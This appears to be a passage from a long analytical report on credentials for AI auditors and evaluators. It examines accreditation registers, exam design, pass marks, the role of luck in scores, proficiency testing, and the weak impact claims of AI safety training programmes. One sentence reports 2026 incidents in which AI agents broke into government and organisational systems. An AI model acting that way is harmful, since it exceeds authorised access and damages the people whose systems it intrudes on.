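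Certifiers have three years to switch to the new edition. The International Accreditation Service (IAS, 2026) will suspend any certifier that it has not assessed against the new edition by 27 March 2029, and will cancel the accreditation if the certifier can't get the suspension lifted within six months. Melconian gives ANAB's deadline as 31 March 2029. Until then, an accredited certificate may come from a certifier assessed against either edition. UKAS assessed PECB's AI certificates against the 2012 edition, so their accreditation doesn't show that PECB meets the new requirements on AI.

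### Companies and people under ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers their AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and procedures for governing AI. The certifiers that audit these systems are accredited separately. They must satisfy ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI.

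India's accreditation body, NABCB, checks these requirements using its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which is a checklist. The certifier lists its documents and fills in one column. NABCB's assessors complete the rest, and the form has space for two rounds of replies from the certifier.

In September 2025, UKAS said that seven certifiers were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and that 12 more had applications under way. Its assessors were watching certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI (2025), the British standards company, announced in November that it was the first to receive UKAS accreditation.

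UKAS had therefore checked that BSI could audit other companies' management of AI, but it had not assessed anyone's personal "lead auditor" certificate. BSI must make sure its auditors are competent, but they don't need a certificate from PECB. Elena's certificate doesn't allow her to certify the hospital, because only a certification body can do that.

One line in an entry on UKAS's register shows whether a body is accredited to certify management systems or people. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for TUV UK, which certifies organisations, cites ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the purpose "to provide management systems certification". It also has a tick for AI management systems beside the company's Croydon office. PECB's entry cites ISO/IEC 17024 and the purpose "to provide certification of persons". Neither accreditation covers testing an AI model. Firms need separate recognition for that,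 such as Singapore's accreditation of testing firms.

### The UK finding and what has happened since

In September 2025, the UK government found that none of the existing AI assurance certifications came from UKAS-accredited organisations. It considered accrediting assurance firms but judged the market too immature, and chose to start with a consortium that would work towards a recognised profession.

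An organisation's accreditation may not cover every certificate it issues, so a buyer needs to know whether it covers the one on offer. PECB, for example, had held UKAS accreditation since June 2021, but for certificates in information security. If it had issued an AI certificate under that accreditation, the certificate would have come from a UKAS-accredited organisation, but UKAS would not have assessed the scheme behind it. The government's finding was limited to UKAS, so it did not settle whether a foreign accreditation body had accredited an AI credential.

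PECB and TRECCERT have since announced ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations, so the finding is out of date. PECB quotes a UKAS director confirming its accreditation, and TRECCERT quotes an ANAB official, which makes both claims more credible than an ordinary advertisement. Accredited certification therefore now exists for AI governance, but these announcements give no evidence that it exists for model testing.

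ISACA has a much longer record. Help Net Security's *ANSI Accreditation Awarded to CISA and CISM Certifications* (2005) reported that ANSI, now ANAB's parent organisation, had accredited ISACA's main credentials for auditors and security managers. The hospital would need to find an entry for the AAIA itself before treating Carla's credential as accredited.

IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page doesn't include the AIGP among the credentials it lists. QA, which sells a preparation course, calls the AIGP "the world's first accredited AI governance credential" in its *Certified AI Governance Professional (AIGP) Certification Guide*, without naming an accreditation body. A candidate who relied on this description could pay for a course in the mistaken belief that ANAB had assessed the AIGP.

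A missing accreditation doesn't prove that an examination is bad. IAPP says it lacks the test data to apply for accreditation of two of its smallest credentials, for privacy professionals in Canada and Asia. A new AI credential could have the same difficulty, because the certifier has to show that its examination gives consistent results and can't do that until enough people have taken it.

### Following a certificate to the register

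The hospital can check Elena's certificate without understanding AI. It first asks her for the exact title, then asks PECB whether the certificate is current and what it covers. ISO/IEC 17024 requires certifiers to answer both questions.

The next step is to find PECB on UKAS's register, where its number is 21923. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for PECB, dated 3 November 2026, includes "PECB Certified ISO/IEC 27001 Lead Auditor", an information-security credential, and links it to version 4.7 of a named certification scheme. Someone with that credential can trace it from their certificate to UKAS's list. To check Elena's credential, the hospital needs to find the same wording with "42001" in place of "27001". PECB's announcement is good evidence that UKAS extended the accreditation, but PECB refers readers to the UKAS schedule for the definitive scope.

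The version number is useful because certifiers change their schemes. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2023) tied the same information-security credential to version 7 of a candidate handbook. Two holders of the credential may have qualified under different rules.

Accreditation can also expire. The document in which IAS (2024) accredited PECB's information-security certificates was valid until 1 January 2026, so an employer who finds a copy now would have to check whether IAS renewed it.

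Some providers describe a course or credential as "internationally accredited" when no register lists it. They may mean that an accreditation body has approved their other products. When EC-Council launched CAIGA, it claimed accreditation only for its other products.

The accreditation may also be for a different activity. PECB says on its *Accreditations and Affiliations* page that ANAB accredits it under ANSI/ASTM E2659, a standard for certificate programmes (courses that lead to a certificate). TRECCERT's ANAB accreditation is for certifying people. Both companies can truthfully say that ANAB accredits them, although ANAB assessed them against different standards. PECB's page also lists its trade association memberships, which a reader could mistake for more accreditations.

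A provider in ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Personnel Certification Bodies* directory might only have applied for accreditation. The directory has separate lists for accredited certifiers, applicants, certifiers seeking to add a credential, and those that have withdrawn. It also lists preliminary applicants, which have met the initial requirements and paid the application fee. The hospital therefore has to check which list the provider is on.

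The accreditor might also be a private company that no other accreditation body has evaluated. Its reviewers may still be careful, but the hospital would have to judge the accreditor as well as the course, when it had hoped accreditation would spare it such judgments.

### How ISTQB accredits courses in AI testing

ISO/IEC 17024 does not cover courses like Anna's, because finishing a course is not certification of persons. Accreditors of courses mostly examine what the provider plans to teach and who will teach it.

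The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) offers a certificate in testing AI systems, and independent companies run courses that prepare people for it. *Certified Tester Accreditation Guidelines to Evaluate Training for the AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen et al., 2021) gives detailed rules for how ISTQB's member boards should judge those courses.

The provider submits a table that matches each learning objective in ISTQB's syllabus to the teaching material that covers it. A second table gives the time for each chapter, which can't be less than the syllabus requires. Reviewers must read all the material. If the slides merely copy the syllabus, the provider must supply notes on what the trainer will say.

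The guidelines set stricter rules for harder learning objectives. If students only have to remember a fact, a lecture is enough. If they have to understand an idea, the course must include a realistic example, and if they have to apply it or use it to analyse a problem, an exercise too. Exercises must come from realistic software projects, and the guidelines rule out "toy" ones. In a live class, students solve the exercises during the lesson and the trainer reviews a solution with them. An online course must provide the solution.

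Trainers must hold at least the certificate they teach. They also need experience in both training and practical testing. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues remind reviewers that speaking at conferences takes different skills from teaching a course.

These rules would exclude many weak providers. A provider selling two hours of video about AI risk could not honestly fill in the timing table, and a trainer who had never tested software would not qualify. But a trainer's certificate shows only that they passed the same examination their students will take.

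The rules also tie the course to the syllabus. Reviewers ignore extra material unless it contradicts the syllabus or disparages ISTQB's programme, so they give no credit for a good lesson on a new danger and may overlook a poor one. The guidelines date from October 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. A course that covered only the syllabus of that time could have met every rule while leaving out much of what a tester of language models needs today.

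### Other marks that courses carry

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a comparable scheme for cyber-security courses, called NCSC Assured Training. Its assessors examine both the course material and how trainers teach it. The UK government named the scheme among existing training that may supply some of the skills an AI auditor needs. But its subject is security, so a course could earn the mark without teaching anyone to check a diagnostic model for errors.

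A university that gives credit for a course takes responsibility for marking students as well as teaching them. In Britain, one credit usually represents ten hours of study, and examiners from other universities review the standard of the marking. An employer can therefore learn how much work a student did and how advanced it was. The number of credits does not show how relevant the work was, since a module on the philosophy of AI and one on testing models can carry the same number.

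National credit rating extends this system to courses outside universities. In Scotland, an approved body judges a course's level and the hours of learning it involves, then gives it a place on the national qualifications framework. TechCentral.ie reported that Qualifications Scotland had rated courses from AICertified, a Dublin company, at level 8, the same level as a Higher National Diploma. AICertified teaches people to use and manage AI at work, so the rating is no evidence that its graduates can evaluate an AI system. AICertified relies on partner organisations in several countries to teach the courses, so an employer would want to know how it keeps their marking consistent.

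Credit rating requires a formal assessment of what students have learned. At ten hours per credit, BlueDot's 30-hour course would be worth three credits, but BlueDot would have to start assessing its participants to qualify.

Private companies also sell marks for continuing professional development (CPD), the training people do to keep their skills up to date. One of these companies, the CPD Standards Office, offers an *AI in Training Standard* to training providers it has already accredited. The standard covers how providers use AI to design, deliver and assess their courses, so a provider could earn it for using a chatbot carefully to prepare a first-aid course. A buyer who saw the mark beside an AI safety course might mistakenly assume that an expert had checked what the course teaches about AI.

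Providers can also choose which CPD company reviews them. In a testimonial for the CPD Standards Office, a development coach says he picked it from "a crowded market" because it cares about its customers. A provider with a weak course would look for a lenient reviewer, though this coach may have wanted a thorough one.

Even strict accreditors can let through too many weak courses if providers are free to try several. In the earlier example, where half the providers were serious and accreditation cost $200 per graduate, serious providers could survive only if the accreditor passed no more than about 30% of weak applicants. Suppose there are three accreditors, each with a 30% pass rate for weak courses, and weak providers apply to one after another until they succeed. If the accreditors make their mistakes independently, the share of weak courses that end up with a mark is:

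1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Serious providers would lose money if employers treated the three marks as equal. In practice, a course that fails one review is more likely to fail the next, so the share of weak courses that pass at least one review would be lower than 66%. It would stay at 30% only if all three accreditors passed the same weak courses.

Accreditation bodies for certifiers could have this problem too, since PECB has held accreditation from at least four of them. Peer evaluation is supposed to prevent it by holding every accreditation body to the same standard. There is no worldwide equivalent for courses, so employers have to find out how strict each mark is.

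### Publishing the whole curriculum

ARENA and BlueDot put their curricula online, where outsiders can inspect them. ARENA publishes its programming exercises with solutions, so a software engineer at the hospital could try one to see how hard it is. Researchers can point out mistakes, and ARENA can add a topic without waiting for anyone to revise an official syllabus.

Other teachers can also reuse the material. TARA's organisers did, which suggests that people who know the subject thought it was good. Because they taught from it for 14 weeks, their choice is better evidence than a testimonial, but it is weaker than a formal review because they didn't have to check every exercise or publish a verdict.

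Publishing course materials openly helps only buyers who can judge them. A hospital manager with no technical staff would learn little from ARENA's exercises and might be helped more by a plain statement that a competent reviewer had approved them. Buyers also learn little about the teaching from published materials, since anyone can download a good curriculum and teach it badly.

The next table compares a review under ISTQB's rules with what an expert could discover from a curriculum online.

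| Fault in the course | Would ISTQB's reviewers find it? | Would an expert reading the curriculum find it? |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a topic in the syllabus | Yes | Yes |
| It allows too little time | Yes, if the provider's timetable is honest | Only if the timetable is online |
| The exercises are unrealistic | Yes | Yes |
| The trainer has no experience of testing | Yes | No |
| The syllabus itself is out of date | No, because they judge the course against it | Yes |
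| The trainer explains things badly | Probably not | No |
| Students have a chatbot do the exercises | No, though solving them in class makes it harder | No |
| The provider drops the hard exercises after approval | Not until someone reviews the course again | Only if the provider updates the website |

Reviewing a course's content is good at finding courses that could not teach the subject to anyone, but it can't show whether a particular student learned it. Two people might attend the same accredited course, with the same realistic exercises and experienced trainer, and only one might notice that a hospital's diagnostic software performs worse for older patients. To find out which one, someone has to give both a system with a known fault and see what they report.

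## Whether an examination measures the ability to evaluate AI

Having every candidate test a faulty system and marking their reports would be slow and expensive, so most certifiers ask questions instead. For a hospital, an examination is valid if people who do well in it also tend to be good at testing medical software. Its validity depends on how closely the questions resemble the job.

### What an evaluator has to be able to do

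The UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, to study the skills AI auditors need, and summarised the results in its 2025 roadmap. All auditors need to know the risks of AI and how to reduce them, the relevant law and ethics, and the sector they are auditing, and to be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. Other skills depend on the role. Governance auditors rely more on leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

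The hospital may want both an auditor who asks who is responsible when the diagnostic software makes a mistake and one who looks for the patients on whom it makes mistakes. An examination that works well for the first auditor could be a poor test of the second.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for experienced evaluators to show that they can design an evaluation, apply its methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. For example, diagnostic software might find every tumour in a trial of 30 patients who each have one. A careful evaluator would work out that software which misses one tumour in 20 would still get a perfect result about 21% of the time, and would ask for more cases before reporting that it misses nothing.

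Auditors seem to learn how to evaluate AI mostly at work. The Turing research found that assurance firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. It listed the AIGP among the existing schemes that may teach some of the skills, but found no clear route into the job.

### Turning the job into questions

Examiners start with a blueprint, which sets how many questions each topic gets. About 41 of the 90 questions in Carla's AAIA examination cover AI operations. ISACA divides this part into seven topics, one of which is techniques for testing AI. If the questions are spread evenly, Carla answered about six on testing. ISACA also lists 23 tasks that an AI auditor performs, such as evaluating whether an organisation has decided who owns each AI risk. None explicitly involves running tests on a model. This blueprint suits someone who reviews a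 company's controls better than someone who tests hospital software.

In June 2026, techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, noted that there was still no agreed competency framework to compare an examination with. A consortium led by BCS, the country's chartered institute for IT, has the task of writing one. Until then, certifiers decide for themselves what the job involves. IAPP surveys qualified professionals, and its examination boards turn the answers into a list of topics. This keeps the questions close to what people in the field already do, but the examination will include little about testing models if few of those surveyed do it.

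IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) includes a sample question in which candidates choose, from five items, the three to track once a model is in use. The options include data drift (a change over time in the data a model receives) and historical training data. Candidates get no credit unless all three choices are right, so a blind guess succeeds one time in ten, compared with one in four for an ordinary question with four options. An evaluator should know the answer, but someone who knows that data drift matters may still not notice it in a hospital's records.

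Examiners can test something closer to an evaluator's work by describing a situation. Suppose some software finds 920 of 1,000 tumours, including 56 of the 80 in patients over 75, and the examiner asks what is wrong with it. The candidate has to see that the software finds 92% of tumours overall but only 70% in the oldest patients. This takes reasoning as well as memory. But the examiner has already separated out the patients over 75, which an evaluator at a hospital would have to think of doing herself.

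Certifiers also try out new questions before counting them. ISACA mixes unscored questions into its examination, and an earlier IAPP handbook for the AIGP listed 85 scored questions and 15 unscored ones. If the strongest candidates keep getting a new question wrong, it may be ambiguous, and the certifier can drop it.

### Where the pass mark comes from

*Cut-scores revisited* describes the Angoff method, which many examiners use to set the cut score. A panel of judges imagines candidates who are only just competent and estimates what proportion of them would answer each question correctly. The judges might estimate 85% for an easy question and 55% for a hard one. The cut score is the average over all judges and questions. If it is 70%, the pass mark on a 40-question test is 28.

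The judges estimate how imaginary people would behave, which *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes as practically impossible to do accurately. It treats the choice of a cut score as a policy decision, not a mathematical technique. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* tested an easier version in which judges answer only yes or no for each question on the same examination.

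The method used to set a pass mark can change it considerably. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, asked six professors to set a pass mark for the same 250 questions in four ways. The Angoff method gave 71.27%, and the other three gave between 62% and 64.49%. On a 40-question test, a candidate would need 29 correct answers under the Angoff method and 25 or 26 under the others. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, also found that the method gave high pass marks. Their 16 nursing professors set 74.4% and 76.8% for two mock examinations, where the traditional pass mark was 60%.

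Instead of imagining hypothetical candidates, examiners can set the pass mark relative to how the real ones perform. In *Standard setting*, a study of medical students in Birmingham, one method put the pass mark a fixed distance below the group's adjusted average. A weaker group then gets a lower pass mark, so a hospital learns little from a pass about whether someone is competent.

Outsiders can't easily see which choices a certifier has made. ISACA requires a score of 450 on a scale from 200 to 800, and IAPP requires 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. Such scales make scores comparable across easier and harder versions of a test, but neither pass mark is a percentage of correct answers. According to *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), people generally understand that 85% correct is enough to pass IAPP's examinations. In IAPP's fictional example, the pass mark is 50 out of 75, or 67%, though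 IAPP warns that real scales vary. IAPP's handbook mentions trial testing, statistical analysis and expert review, but does not name the method its experts use.

### How much luck there is in a score

In June 2026, Certiprof, a company that sells professional certificates, announced a lead auditor examination for ISO/IEC 42001 with 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes. Assume that each question has four options, wrong answers cost nothing and the pass mark is 28. A candidate who knows 24 answers and guesses the other 16 needs at least four lucky guesses. The chance of getting them is:

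1 − Σ C(16, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(16 − k), summed over k = 0 to 3, ≈ 60%

Sixteen guesses produce four correct answers on average, so a candidate who knows 60% of the answers averages 70%, the pass mark. The next table gives other candidates' chances of passing. Its last column assumes that they can take the test four times in a year, which is ISACA's limit for the AAIA, and learn nothing between attempts.

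| Answers the candidate knows | Average score with guessing | Chance of passing at one attempt | Chance of passing within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 10% | 35% |
| 22 | 26.5 | 28% | 74% |
| 24 | 28 | 60% | 97% |
| 26 | 29.5 | 90% | Over 99% |

Real candidates can often rule out an option or two, so they would do better than this. Small changes in the pass mark also make a large difference. The candidate who knows 24 answers would pass 99% of the time if the examiners had set the pass mark at 25, but only 37% of the time if they had set it at 29.

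Examiners can allow for guessing when they set the pass mark. *Clinically relevant pharmacokinetic knowledge on antibiotic dosing among intensive care professionals* raised the judges' estimates to include the marks expected from guessing. Under its formula, an estimate of 60% for a four-option question becomes 64%, which raises the pass mark on a test of 40 such questions from 24 to 26.

Luck also comes from tiredness and from which topics happen to come up. Examiners estimate its total effect from the test's reliability, r, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently a test ranks candidates. The standard error is the typical gap between the score someone gets and the average they would get over many equivalent versions of the test:

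standard error = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely candidates' scores vary. With a standard deviation of 5 marks and a reliability of 0.80, the standard error is 5 × √0.20, or about 2.2 marks.

Suppose the pass mark is 28, and over many versions of the examination one candidate would average 30 and another would average 26. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the stronger candidate fails about 13% of the time and the weaker one passes about 25% of the time. (The two risks differ because a score of exactly 28 is a pass.) If the average for all candidates were 30, more than a third would score between 26 and 30, where a different set of questions could easily have changed the result.

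A longer test reduces the problem. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Lengthening the test from 40 questions to 90, the length of the AAIA, gives k = 2.25 and raises the reliability from 0.80 to 0.90. If the pass mark stayed at 70%, a candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would pass about 2% of the time instead of 10%. But if the questions are about definitions, the longer test is just a more precise measure of how well someone knows definitions.

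### What certifiers publish about their examinations

Employers can't do these calculations for the AAIA or the AIGP because ISACA's candidate guide and IAPP's handbook give neither a pass rate nor a reliability figure. Two providers of practice material, Open Exam Prep's *100+ Free AAIA Practice Questions* and AIGP Test, both state that the certifiers don't publish pass rates. AIGP Test gives its own estimate that about half of candidates fail the AIGP at the first attempt, but a company that helps people prepare has reason to make the examination sound difficult.

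Other fields are more open about examination results. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) cites a published pass rate of about 34% for one construction-management examination in spring 2024, when 233 of 691 candidates passed. A pass rate doesn't show whether the examination was hard or the candidates were weak, but an outsider could use it with a reliability figure and the spread of scores to estimate how many results were due to luck.

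The most useful evidence would be a study of how well certified people later evaluate AI systems. No published study appears to link the AAIA, the AIGP or any other AI audit credential to its holders' later work. Even a fairly good result would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose examination scores correlated at 0.4 with the quality of later work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both followed a bell curve, a candidate from the top half of scores would have about a 63% chance of being in the top half of evaluators, compared with 50% for someone picked at random.

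### Examinations in which candidates do the work

EC-Council lets CAIGA candidates consult their materials during the examination, which is realistic because auditors look things up too. But candidates have four hours for 120 questions, or two minutes per question, only slightly more than the 100 seconds Carla had. That is enough time to judge evidence the examiner provides, but not to find it themselves.

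Some large examinations give marks for practical work. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), operating office software accounts for 60% of the marks at the first level of China's National Computer Rank Examination and 80% at the second. Cybersecurity examinations can be more practical still. OffSec's OSCP is a well-known certificate in penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. Candidates have nearly 24 hours to attack a set of machines and another 24 to write their report.

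An examiner could test AI evaluators in the same way, by giving them a diagnostic model with several planted faults, a set of patient records and a day to write a report. Marking the report would be harder than marking a break-in, which either succeeds or doesn't. A candidate who listed 50 possible faults would probably include the planted ones, so the examiner would have to take marks off for false alarms. A candidate might also find a real fault that the examiner didn't know about.

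Skilled people would need to read the reports. If two examiners each spent three hours on a report at $100 an hour, marking alone would cost $600, more than ISACA charges its members to sit the AAIA. One task is also a small sample of what an evaluator might face, and a candidate who knows medical images well could happen to get that topic. If a single four-hour task had a reliability of 0.40, the examiner would need six of them, or 24 hours of testing, to reach 0.80 under the Spearman–Brown formula.

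A certifier could therefore use a shorter written test to screen out people who lack basic knowledge, then give the practical examination only to those who pass. The hospital would still need to know whether a certificate holder had passed the practical examination or only the written test.

### Giving several evaluators the same system

Proficiency testing applies a similar idea to people and firms that already do the work. ISO/IEC 17043 requires the providers of these tests to be competent and impartial. According to ANSI, a laboratory can use the results to spot an emerging problem and to give evidence of its competence.

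Accredited laboratories already do this routinely. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires them to compare their results with those of others, according to ILAC (2024), one of the two associations that Global ACI replaced. Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024) notes that the standard permits comparisons other than proficiency tests but gives no guidance on what these might be, and ILAC points out that some of them assume the laboratories are competent. The hospital should therefore ask David's firm whether it has taken part in a proficiency test, and how it did.

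Providers often express a result as a z-score, one of the methods in the statistical standard ISO 13528:

z = (reported value − correct value) / allowed spread

Suppose a provider sends evaluators software that misses 30% of tumours in patients over 75, and scores their estimates of that rate using a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An evaluator who reports 33% has a z-score of 0.75, and one who reports 18% has a z-score of −3. By convention, a score within 2 of zero is satisfactory, and a score 3 or more away from zero calls for action.

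In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed proficiency testing for AI evaluators, modelled on the tests that forensic scientists take. Where feasible, the organisers would include test cases in evaluators' ordinary work without telling them. This would show how carefully evaluators work when they don't think they are being checked, which an examination can't show.

A test with planted faults would also be difficult to arrange. Evaluating hospital software may take weeks and involve interviews with doctors, so a convincing fake case would be expensive, and a handful of cases doesn't reliably distinguish good evaluators from mediocre ones. Suppose a good evaluator finds 90% of planted faults, a mediocre one finds 60%, and passing requires finding at least four out of five. The good evaluator would pass 92% of the time, but the mediocre one would still pass 34% of the time.

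Agreement between evaluators doesn't prove that they are right. If nobody knows the correct answer and the provider treats the participants' average as correct, a group that relies on the same faulty method will get excellent scores. Kalkar and colleagues argue that applying a method properly does not show that the method can support the conclusion, and they want separate studies of the methods.

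Kalkar and colleagues would also model a new credential for evaluators on the AIGP, so the proficiency tests would have to provide most of the evidence of practical skill. They acknowledge that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators do not exist yet. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work at Humane Intelligence, which could gain business from growing demand for independent evaluation, though its staff might also have to take the tests.

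### When an AI system can answer the questions

AI systems can now pass many professional examinations. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) put 1,171 questions from 30 ISTQB examinations to 60 language models. GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 65%, the pass mark for ISTQB's entry-level certificate, on every examination. Stronger models have come out since. When the researchers reworded the questions, the best models' scores fell, so these models may have relied partly on memory. Models could also memorize a certifier's questions if it used the same ones for years.

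A candidate with access to a chatbot could therefore pass without knowing the subject, and certifiers rely on supervision to prevent this. ISACA lets candidates sit the AAIA at home, but they must show the proctor the room and use a mirror to show the webcam the edges of the screen. They may not take notes or open other programs. IAPP's home candidates photograph their surroundings, and they may not wear headphones or repeatedly look off camera. IAPP's proctors see the webcam view but not the candidate's screen, so they might notice a phone on the desk but depend on the testing software to block programs on the computer. A test centre is safer because candidates use its computers and leave their own devices outside.

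Leaked questions are an older threat that supervision doesn't stop. IAPP warns candidates against websites that claim to have its live questions. It changes about 10% to 15% of an examination's content each year, so most of a leaked set would still be current a year later. A candidate could memorise the leaked questions, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and pass without the proctor seeing anything wrong.

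Even a perfectly supervised examination may lose some of its value if a chatbot can answer the questions in seconds, because a hospital then gains less by hiring someone who can answer them from memory. The hospital still needs someone who knows enough to notice when the chatbot's advice is wrong, but an evaluator's most valuable skills are now those that add to what the software can do.

Certifiers could let candidates use AI and set harder tasks, because evaluators will use AI at work. The CAIGA course includes an AI assistant, but EC-Council's launch announcement doesn't specify whether candidates may use it in the examination. Examiners would have to try each task on the latest models first, since a task that needed an expert one year might not the next. AI may be able to do practical tasks too. Kalkar and colleagues cite incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into government data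 and other organisations' systems, so an unsupervised penetration test would not prove much about the candidate.

### Knowledge that dates before the certificate expires

A candidate who studied the EU's AI Act for an examination in early 2026 would have learned that its duties for many high-risk systems were to begin that August. Legislators have since postponed them, and Melconian gives December 2027 as the new date for AI used to assess students. The candidate's certificate may still be valid even though the date they learned is out of date.

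Technical knowledge can go out of date just as quickly. ISACA's June 2025 outline of the AAIA doesn't mention AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) by name, although some of its topics, such as vulnerabilities, could cover them. EC-Council promotes CAIGA partly on the grounds that auditors must now trace what an agent did and determine whether a person could have stopped it. Examiners have a reason to prefer questions about methods, because methods last longer than facts. For example, comparing a model's results for older and younger patients will still be good practice in ten years.

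Certifiers reply that they update their examinations and make certificates expire. At IAPP's rate of change, roughly 20% to 30% of the AIGP's content could be new by the end of a holder's two-year term. New candidates would be tested on that content, but the holder would not have been.

Continuing education, which both the AIGP and the AAIA require, is supposed to fill the gap. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* sets the requirement at 10 hours a year on AI, which can also count towards ISACA's other credentials. That is a third as long as Anna's BlueDot course. It might be enough for an evaluator who works with AI every day, and a new course can cover a recent danger sooner than an examination board can. But completing the hours, like Anna's certificate, shows only that someone spent time on a subject. If they don't work in the field, nobody has checked whether they could still do the job.

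The gap can be longer than the certificate's term suggests. Candidates have five years after passing the AAIA to apply for certification, and they start reporting hours of AI education in the calendar year after they are certified. Someone who passed in 2025 and kept up their main audit qualification could apply in 2030 and appear newly certified, with no examination or required AI training in between. ISACA doesn't let people resit the examination during those five years or while they hold the certificate, so this person couldn't retake it to show the hospital that their knowledge was current.

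## What AI safety programmes publish about their results, and what it proves

Most grant-funded programmes set no final examination and instead report where their graduates work. An employer hiring a MATS graduate doesn't much mind whether the programme taught her the skills or selected her because she already had them. This matters to a donor, though, because funding her fellowship achieves little if she would have become the same researcher without it. Programmes use the same job-placement percentages to impress employers, applicants and donors, although each group needs to know something different.

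### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, an impact-evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. The programmes included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, as well as fellowships that prepare people for policy work. The auditor used AI to find the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
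|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

The lack of comparison groups is the most surprising result, because the programmes already have what they need to create them. According to the audit, every programme scores its applicants numerically, keeps their contact details and rejects most of them.

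The counts cover only public material, and one person decided what qualified. The 17 also overlap, because the auditor counted Kairos and two programmes it runs, SPAR and Pathfinder, separately. But a programme that had followed up its rejected applicants would have had good reason to mention it, so the count of zero for such follow-ups is probably right.

Some of the most impressive figures appeared only in advertising. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme in London, wrote in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave a figure of 70% in an appeal for donations and included the counts (58 of 83). Neither had published an impact report. MATS and ARENA publish impact reports, and their figures are more modest and come with limitations.

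AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, yet it was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The auditor concluded that rigour seemed to fall as funding rose. A MATS staff member explained this differently, saying that the camp sought the assessment because its fundraising had gone badly, while richer programmes had no such need. If so, donors could get better evidence by asking for it before they give.

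The audit quickly prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

### Percentages and the people behind them

BlueDot Impact tells prospective students that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. The auditor found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method.

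Suppose 1,000 people start a course, 600 finish, 300 answer a survey and 75 of them report an impactful job. The provider could truthfully report a 25% success rate among respondents, but those 75 people are only 12.5% of graduates and 7.5% of those who started. If 25 of them already had their jobs when they enrolled, only 50 people moved into one, or 5% of those who started.

The 25% is also hard to interpret because BlueDot reports more than 10,000 alumni on its own page but says that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which would be a large part of that field. BlueDot may be counting jobs outside the field, or the percentage may describe only some of its courses.

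MATS makes its figures easier to check. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people replied, or 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which makes 78%. Nobody knows from the survey what the other 54% of alumni were doing. If r is the response rate and y is the share of respondents who said yes, the true share among all alumni must lie between:

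r × y and r × y + (1 − r)

The lower figure assumes that none of the alumni who didn't respond were working in the field, and the higher one assumes that all of them were. For MATS, the range runs from 36% (0.46 × 0.78) to 90%. Its width depends only on the response rate, so a survey with 7,200 replies instead of 72 would give an equally wide range if 54% of alumni still hadn't answered.

| Response rate, if 78% of respondents say yes | Lowest possible share of all alumni | Highest possible share |
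|---|---|---|
| 46% | 36% | 90% |
| 70% | 55% | 85% |
| 90% | 70% | 80% |

The extremes are unlikely, but people with good news may be more likely to respond. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be working in the field, the true share would be about 57%.

Percentages can also describe a smaller group than the reader has in mind. In the same survey, 54% of the 72 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Even if all 39 people who got past the first round gave details, only about 25 had accepted offers, or 35% of respondents. The other respondents had not necessarily failed, because some may have been happily doing a PhD or independent research.

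A programme can replace most of the survey by looking alumni up online, where many researchers list their employers. MATS said in 2024 that it was doing this because the survey was incomplete. In a later recruitment post, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS gave "about 80% of alumni", and its current figure is 75% of those from before 2026. These figures could all be right, because they describe different groups at different times, and recent graduates have had less time to find work. To tell whether results were improving, a reader would need the same measure for each cohort, taken at the same interval after it finished.

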